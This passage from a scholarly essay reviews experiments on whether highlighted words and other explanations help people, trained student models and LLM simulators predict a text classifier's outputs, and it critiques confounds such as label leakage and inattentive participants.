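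Readers could also see correctly which words are important but misunderstand what "important" means. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two possible readings in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). A highlight can be a summary, which keeps enough of the text to make the decision from, or it can be evidence for a decision the model has already made, possibly using other parts of the text. A reader who takes the highlighted words as a summary would expect edits elsewhere to leave the decision unchanged, which would be a mistake if the highlights were only evidence.

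### Inventing reasons

According to Qu and colleagues, participants who saw randomly highlighted words in Schuff and colleagues' experiment made up incorrect explanations for why those words were predictive. The original paper supports a weaker claim. Participants had to give a rating, but comments were optional. Schuff and colleagues print a selection of these comments but don't report how many participants tried to explain a highlight.

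A few comments describe the reasoning of a model that didn't exist. One worker wrote of an unhighlighted surname, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". Another concluded that the AI must be judging the "it" in "took care of it" in isolation, because the spaces between words had no colour. Other people rejected the highlights instead of explaining them. One was unsure why a red full stop would be important and gave it only a 3. A German participant complained that the system had weighted "thunderstorms" far too low and "year" too high.

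Qu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence that people can find a reason for almost any highlight. Participants decided whether puzzling words suggested a positive or negative review, and listed situations in which a reviewer might use them that way. One such word was "problems", which the classifier treated as positive. Participants who had no further information agreed with the classifier 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

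Participants across all groups listed 3,447 situations. The researchers counted a situation as valid if it suited the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if the classifier used the word in the opposite way. This is a reasonable measure of whether people could justify their answers, but a valid situation could still support the wrong sentiment. For example, "minutes" can suggest a product that took five minutes to install or one that broke within minutes. The classifier for car products treated the word as positive, while the one for pet products treated it as negative.

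These participants had to give reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how often people invent them unprompted. They also weren't predicting the output for a whole review, in which other words might have made the answer obvious. The 50% figure applies to words selected for being confusing, and people would presumably do much better with a word like "terrific".

### Highlights for a false label

If people can justify either answer, highlights might also make a false prediction look convincing. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested this with film reviews and a neural network that was right 87% of the time. Participants sometimes saw the network's real prediction and sometimes the opposite label, in each case with highlights that supported the label shown. The paper names these conditions inconsistently, but its description and printed example both show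 that the label changed along with the highlights. In the example, a review that begins "another enjoyable warner flick" appears once as positive and once as negative.

The researchers recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers and gave each of them 25 reviews. For each review, the workers answered "Is the classification correct?" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers excluded people who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, which left 140 participants. Average agreement was 3.74 with the real predictions and 3.58 with the false ones, a statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny difference.

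Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people. The participants were certainly poor at spotting false labels, but it's unclear whether the highlights were responsible. Suppose a careful reader ignores the highlights, judges every review correctly, and answers 5 when the label is right and 1 when it's wrong. If the network was right on 87% of the reviews, this reader's average scores would be

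real predictions: 0.87 × 5 + 0.13 × 1 = 4.48

false predictions: 0.13 × 5 + 0.87 × 1 = 1.52

The gap would be almost 3 points, compared with the 0.16 that Schneider and colleagues found. Real readers wouldn't be this confident or accurate, but such a large discrepancy suggests that many participants barely read the reviews. The researchers removed only participants who spent less than five seconds per question, which isn't enough time to read a typical film review. Inattentive people may tend to agree with whatever label they see. A group that saw the same false labels without highlights would have shown how much the highlights added.

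The question was also about whether the label was correct, not what the network would output. A person could believe a false label for one review and still predict the network's output well on the next, or reject the false label and predict poorly.

### Do people like highlighted words?

The fake-review study *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* compared highlights with short written explanations. In each of six rounds, 166 online shoppers saw a product review with both kinds of explanation and rated which was better on several measures, from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

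| Quality | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

All six preferences are statistically significant. The tests treated each person's six rounds as independent, but the averages are so far above zero that this hardly affects the result. Most of the six qualities overlap heavily, so they shouldn't count as six separate findings. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so participants were probably expressing one general preference.

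Their comments fit the ratings. Most were negative about highlighting, and people described it as confusing or arbitrary. A small minority liked it because it was quick to take in.

In one review, for example, the writer calls the product a Christmas present for a daughter and later a birthday present for a son. The written explanation pointed out the contradiction, but the highlights only coloured individual words, so readers had to work out for themselves what was suspicious about them.

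But the two formats explained different models. The highlights came from LRP applied to a dedicated fake-review classifier, while ChatGPT classified the reviews itself and wrote its own explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* says the prompt was meant to reflect how people judge reviews, not to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The prompt also asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The researchers didn't test whether the contradiction about the presents affected ChatGPT's answer. If it didn't, a reader persuaded by the explanation would have learned something about the review but nothing useful for predicting the model's answers.

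Participants never had to predict an output, so the study doesn't show which format would help them do so. In the experiments that measured both, people's ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Highlights could be unpopular because they show that a classifier relies on words that make no sense as evidence, and a person would need to know this to predict its mistakes.

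## Language models in place of human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so few are large enough to detect a modest benefit from highlights. Nguyen paid three cents per guess, or $243 for the 8,100 judgements of film reviews. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a language model guess a classifier's outputs for 20 texts in each of 24,560 experimental settings, at a total cost of about $7. At Nguyen's rate, those 491,000 guesses would have cost almost $15,000.

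Models can replace people in two ways. Researchers can train a student model to imitate the classifier, with explanations as part of its training data. Or they can give a language model the same instructions and examples a human participant would get and have it predict the classifier's output, which is called an LLM simulator. Both approaches make it practical to compare dozens of explanation methods, but the results apply to people only if people respond to explanations in a similar way.

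### Training students on highlights

Pruthi and colleagues used student models to rank seven explanation methods. The teacher was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDB reviews. The students were another BERT, a larger BERT, and two BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text in both directions. Each student trained on 1,000 to 8,000 reviews labelled with the teacher's outputs. Some also received the 10% of words that an explanation method had scored highest. The test reviews had no highlights, so the highlights couldn't reveal the teacher's outputs.

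A network needs some way to learn from a highlight. One option is to penalise it for paying attention to the wrong words:

penalty = λ × Σ over words w of e(w) × ln( e(w) / a(w) )

Here a(w) is the share of the student's attention on word w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target e(w) is equal for all highlighted words and almost zero for the rest. Suppose a 100-word review has ten highlighted words. If the student spreads its attention evenly over the whole review, the sum is about ln(0.1 / 0.01) = 2.3. If it puts half its attention on the highlighted words, the sum falls to ln(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.7. Training with this penalty should lead the student to attend to similar words in new reviews.

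The other option is to have the student predict both the teacher's output and which words are highlighted. This also works for a student without attention.

The table shows how often three of the students matched the teacher on new reviews. "Trivial" highlights are the first 10% of words when the teacher's output is positive and the next 10% when it is negative. Layer conductance assigns scores to units inside the network, then converts them into word scores.

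| Highlights in training | BERT, attention penalty, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, attention penalty, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, two tasks, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 82.1% | 71.1% |
| Random | 92.4% | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 88.3% | 72.4% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
| Gradient size | 92.4% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Gradient times input | 92.2% | 83.8% | 77.0% |
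| DeepLIFT | 93.4% | 83.5% | 74.8% |
| Layer conductance | 93.5% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 85.5% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% |

Across all students, the teacher's attention was the most useful explanation, followed by integrated gradients and layer conductance. Plain gradients and LIME were among the least useful. For the BERT student in the table, attention removed about a third of the disagreements with the teacher, while LIME made no difference.

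Pruthi and colleagues report that attention improved the student in the last column by up to 7 points, but random highlights improved it by 4.7 points and trivial ones by 6.3. Learning a second task may have helped this student whatever the highlights contained. Attention's advantage over random words was only 2.3 points, which is closer to its advantage for the BERT student.

Different students ranked the methods similarly, but not identically. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average τ across students and training procedures was 0.52, so two rankings agreed on roughly three pairs in four on average. For some combinations, τ was as low as 0.28.

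LIME's low rank is surprising because it came first on both deletion measures that Pruthi and colleagues tried. They suggest that LIME has an advantage on those measures because it learns its weights from texts with missing words, which resemble the texts in the deletion tests. They also ran LIME with only two samples per word, or roughly 500 for a typical review. Nguyen's workers did worse with 500 samples than with 5,000, so LIME might have ranked higher with more samples.

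### What the students may have learned

These results don't necessarily mean that the students learned anything specific to the teacher. The test reviews appear to have been ordinary ones, on which the teacher was nearly always right, so a student could match it more often just by getting better at recognising sentiment.

Highlights can help a student model learn the true labels. In a separate experiment, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the teacher with people who had labelled film reviews and marked the words that supported each label. With 600 training reviews, the marked words raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. To separate learning the true labels from learning the teacher's own errors in the main experiment, we would need to know how often students matched the teacher on its mistakes, which Pruthi and colleagues don't report.

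Their test with 30 crowdworkers, described earlier, was far too small to detect a benefit like the 2.6 points that attention gave the BERT student, so it neither supports nor contradicts the students' ranking.

People probably learn differently than a network does. The workers saw 40 explained reviews rather than thousands, and no penalty forced them to pay attention to the highlighted words. They also already knew what words like "hilarious" meant. So highlights that help a network find the sentiment in a review might tell a person very little.

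### Showing the student highlights during the test

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also uses student models, but shows them highlights on the test items. One chapter, which reprints a 2025 conference paper, compares highlights on single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The classifiers decide how two texts are related. They judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither in the SNLI dataset, and whether evidence supports a claim in FEVER.

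For each kind of explanation, Sun trained one student S_e with explanations and another student S_0 without them. The score is

gain = F1( S_e(x, e), T(x) ) − F1( S_0(x), T(x) )

where x is a test item, e is its explanation and T(x) is the original classifier's output. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines how many cases of a class the student finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

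Sun computed explanations from Shapley values, attention and gradient-based scores. The table gives the range of gains in F1 points across the three methods when symbols marked the important words in the text.

| Classifier and dataset | Single words | Pairs of words | Pairs of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.0 to 2.7 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 1.7 to 3.9 | 2.6 to 4.3 | 3.8 to 5.2 |
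| BART, SNLI | 1.5 to 8.3 | 3.6 to 4.7 | 6.6 to 7.9 |
| BART, FEVER | 0.7 to 6.7 | 1.3 to 5.5 | 1.8 to 7.2 |

Every explanation helped, and pairs of phrases usually helped most. The format also mattered a lot. Shapley highlights on single words improved the BART student by 8.3 points on SNLI when symbols marked the words in place, but by only 3.4 points when the same words were listed after the text. This 4.9-point difference is larger than most of the differences between kinds of explanation.

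Free-text explanations can leak the output when a student sees them at test time, as Sun acknowledges. Highlights can too, because the choice of words depends on the classifier. Sun argues that highlights contain no information beyond the input, but Pruthi and colleagues' trivial highlights consist entirely of words from the input and would still give away the output every time.

The chapter has no random-highlight control for this test, although it uses random baselines for several others. Some of the gain could therefore come from leakage, and some from an effect like the one in Pruthi and colleagues' study, where a BiLSTM gained 4.7 points from random words. The chapter also gives no confidence intervals, which makes gains of one or two points hard to interpret.

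### The claim about people

Sun cites Pruthi and colleagues for the claim that automated scores of this kind correlate "strongly with human studies" and are a reliable proxy for human experiments. Their paper doesn't show this. The only people who tried to predict a classifier in it were the 30 crowdworkers, and it reports no correlation between the crowdworkers' results and the student models'.

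The paper reports one strong correlation (−0.72): the more Pruthi and colleagues removed of the words that people had marked in film reviews, the lower the students' accuracy. The students' scores are therefore sensitive to the quality of highlights, at least for this simple kind of damage, but the experiment did not test whether people would benefit from the same highlights. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checking explanations with their intended users where possible.

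Even a perfect match with the crowdworkers' order would have been weak evidence, because a random ranking of the three methods tested would match it one time in six.

### Prompting a language model to guess

ConSim replaces the trained student with an LLM. The LLM is given a description of the task and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. Explanations can accompany the task description and the first 20 texts, but not the new ones. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. The procedure is close to the forward test that Hase and Bansal gave to people. Like them, Poché and colleagues compared the results with predictions made without explanations.

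The explanations in ConSim are concepts rather than highlights. A concept is a pattern in the classifier's internal numbers, and the simulator receives a short list of the words that activate the concept most strongly. For a classifier that sorts biographies by occupation, one concept might appear as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", with a note that it supports the class "dentist".

The simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the prompt used the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its guesses. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then had to work out what each label meant, and explanations clearly helped.

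The methods for finding concepts ranked in almost the same order when two versions of Google's Gemini replaced GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of simulator. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking would hold for people, since language models may share tendencies that people don't have.

### Word attributions make little difference

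In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and extended it to word attributions. The main simulator was Qwen-3.5-9B, and the classifiers covered film reviews, news topics, emotions and occupations. Each simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, either with or without scores for the important words, and then predicted the outputs for new texts.

Each simulator made about 10,000 guesses for each type of prompt, so the experiment could detect much smaller effects than Hase and Bansal's study, which collected 190 responses from people who saw LIME on text.

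| Simulator | Effect of LIME's word attributions |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Small, significant improvement |
| Gemma-4-12B | No significant effect |
| Phi-4 | No significant effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Significantly worse |

Concepts did slightly better, improving accuracy by about one to three percentage points for the first three simulators. But Llama was less accurate with concepts, word attributions or free-text explanations than with the 20 examples alone.

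Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama was a less capable simulator, and point out that the results agree much better without it. Llama did match the classifiers less often than the other three simulators did. Still, it's risky to discard a simulator because its results differ, especially when nobody knows which of the four responds to explanations most like a person.

They chose LIME because it ranked first among the attribution methods they tried with Qwen. But its average lead over each of the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and none of the differences between attribution methods were significant. An LLM simulator that scores the methods so similarly is of little use for choosing between them. Pruthi and colleagues' students, by contrast, showed a clear difference between attention and LIME.

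### High scores from the class names alone

The simulators may have changed their guesses so little because they were already relying on their own judgement. They scored above 70% on several datasets when the prompt contained only a task description and the class names.

This score of 70% is surprisingly high. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct output. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match half of the mistakes.

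So the simulators must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers without having seen those mistakes. Some texts are probably ambiguous or misleading to most models. In other cases the dataset's label may be wrong, so a simulator and a classifier that both read the text correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Either way, a score of 70% doesn't show that the simulator learned anything about the particular classifier.

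The shortcut is clearer on IMDB film reviews. Simulators that saw only the class names agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time. Across all types of prompt, simulators agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, about what we'd expect from a good reader who knows nothing about the classifier. Seeing 20 of its outputs, half of them wrong, didn't help them predict its mistakes.

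Across all the datasets, a simulator gave the same answer under any two types of prompt 77% to 90% of the time. The content of the explanations also seemed to make little difference. In one set of biographies, one method linked the class "dentist" to words about teeth, while another showed only that words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against that class. The average score was 71.2% with each method.

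Poché and colleagues told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even when its own answer differed, which generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most on the difficult task of distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own initial answers were less reliable.

These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations might have contained little useful information, and then a good simulator would have been right not to change its predictions. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step. The much stronger models now available might be better at predicting the classifier's label instead of giving their own.

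### Hidden class names reward leakage

ConSim hid the class names so that a simulator could not classify the text immediately. Poché and colleagues later showed that this creates a different problem. They invented an explanation that names the class but contains no information about how the classifier works. If the classifier's output is "surgeon", the explanation lists the concept "surgeon".

When the prompt included the real class names, this explanation improved the average score by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. When the names were hidden, it improved the score by 13.8 points over no explanation, 2.2 points more than the best genuine method did, because it showed the simulator that Class_0 meant "surgeon".

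Revealing what the labels mean can raise a simulator's score even if the simulator learns nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. Suppose there are three classes, the classifier is right on half of the texts, and the simulator doesn't know which label stands for which class. The simulator will match the classifier about a third of the time. Once an explanation reveals the labels, the simulator can classify each text itself. If it always finds the true class, it will match the classifier on the half that the classifier got right, and its score will rise from about 33% to 50%.

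The 20 example texts don't reveal the labels as clearly, because the classifier is wrong on half of them. In a film-review task, Class_1 could appear next to as many negative reviews as positive ones.

Poché and colleagues tested this problem only with concepts, but word attributions would probably cause it too. If the words that support Class_1 are always "hilarious", "brilliant" and "terrific", a simulator can work out that Class_1 means positive, even when the classifier has misjudged the review. Replacing the class names in the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because related words would still reveal what each class means.

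They recommend that researchers who hide the class names always include, for comparison, an explanation that deliberately leaks the labels. If a genuine method does no better than this one, it may also be succeeding by leaking the labels.

### Words, sentences and two kinds of substitute

In other tasks, explanations can strongly affect the predictions of LLM simulators. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used GPT-5-mini to predict how three language models would answer a question about a passage. The simulator saw the model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of that answer. The table shows how the explanations changed the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

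| Explanation | Change in exact matches, in points |
|---|---|
| Most important single word or token | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The selected evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Whole sentences helped far more than single tokens, perhaps because a token such as a date means little without context. These results may not apply to text classifiers, where a single word like "dreadful" can be informative on its own.

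Step-by-step reasoning from one model also helped predict the answers of other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the questions that would help predict any competent model.

The study also trained student models on the same explanations, following Pruthi and colleagues. For step-by-step reasoning, the students' gains correlated positively in rank with GPT-5-mini's across the three models. For explanations based on important words and sentences, the correlations were weak or negative. With only three models, these correlations are very uncertain, but they don't support treating a trained student and an LLM simulator as interchangeable. A researcher who wants to approximate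 people would need to know which one to use.

### Do people guess the way models do?

There is little direct evidence that language models can take the place of human participants in these studies. Poché and colleagues cite De Bona and colleagues (2024) for the finding that language models' results correlate highly with human performance, but acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the explanation methods in ConSim the same way.

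A high correlation could also be misleading. If people and language models both ignore the explanations and judge the text for themselves, they will find the same items easy or hard, so their scores will correlate even if the explanations would help one group and not the other. An evaluation of highlights should check whether seeing them improves both groups' scores by a similar amount.

People and models can respond very differently to the same explanation. In Treviso and Martins's test with pairs of sentences, the machine listener did far better than people. It seemed to have learned a code that people couldn't understand. An ordinary LLM simulator isn't trained with the explainer, so it might respond more like people do.

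For film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues' crowdworkers predicted 68% to 75% of a classifier's outputs on a balanced sample, while the LLM simulators predicted only about half on theirs. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the classifiers differed and the workers saw twice as many examples. But simulators that nearly always recognise the true sentiment seem to be poor models of those workers.

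People may also benefit less from explanations than simulators do. People gained two points from verbal explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, while GPT-5-mini gained 18 to 24 points from step-by-step reasoning in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. The questions and explanations differed, so this gap doesn't measure how far people and simulators disagree, but it does make it unsafe to assume that people will gain a lot whenever a simulator does.

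A proper test of whether LLMs can stand in for human participants would give both the same texts, highlights and instructions, and would include control groups that see random highlights or none. Researchers could then compare how much the highlights help people and LLMs predict the classifier's output, especially when the classifier is wrong. Running the LLMs would cost almost nothing, but the test would still need many human participants.
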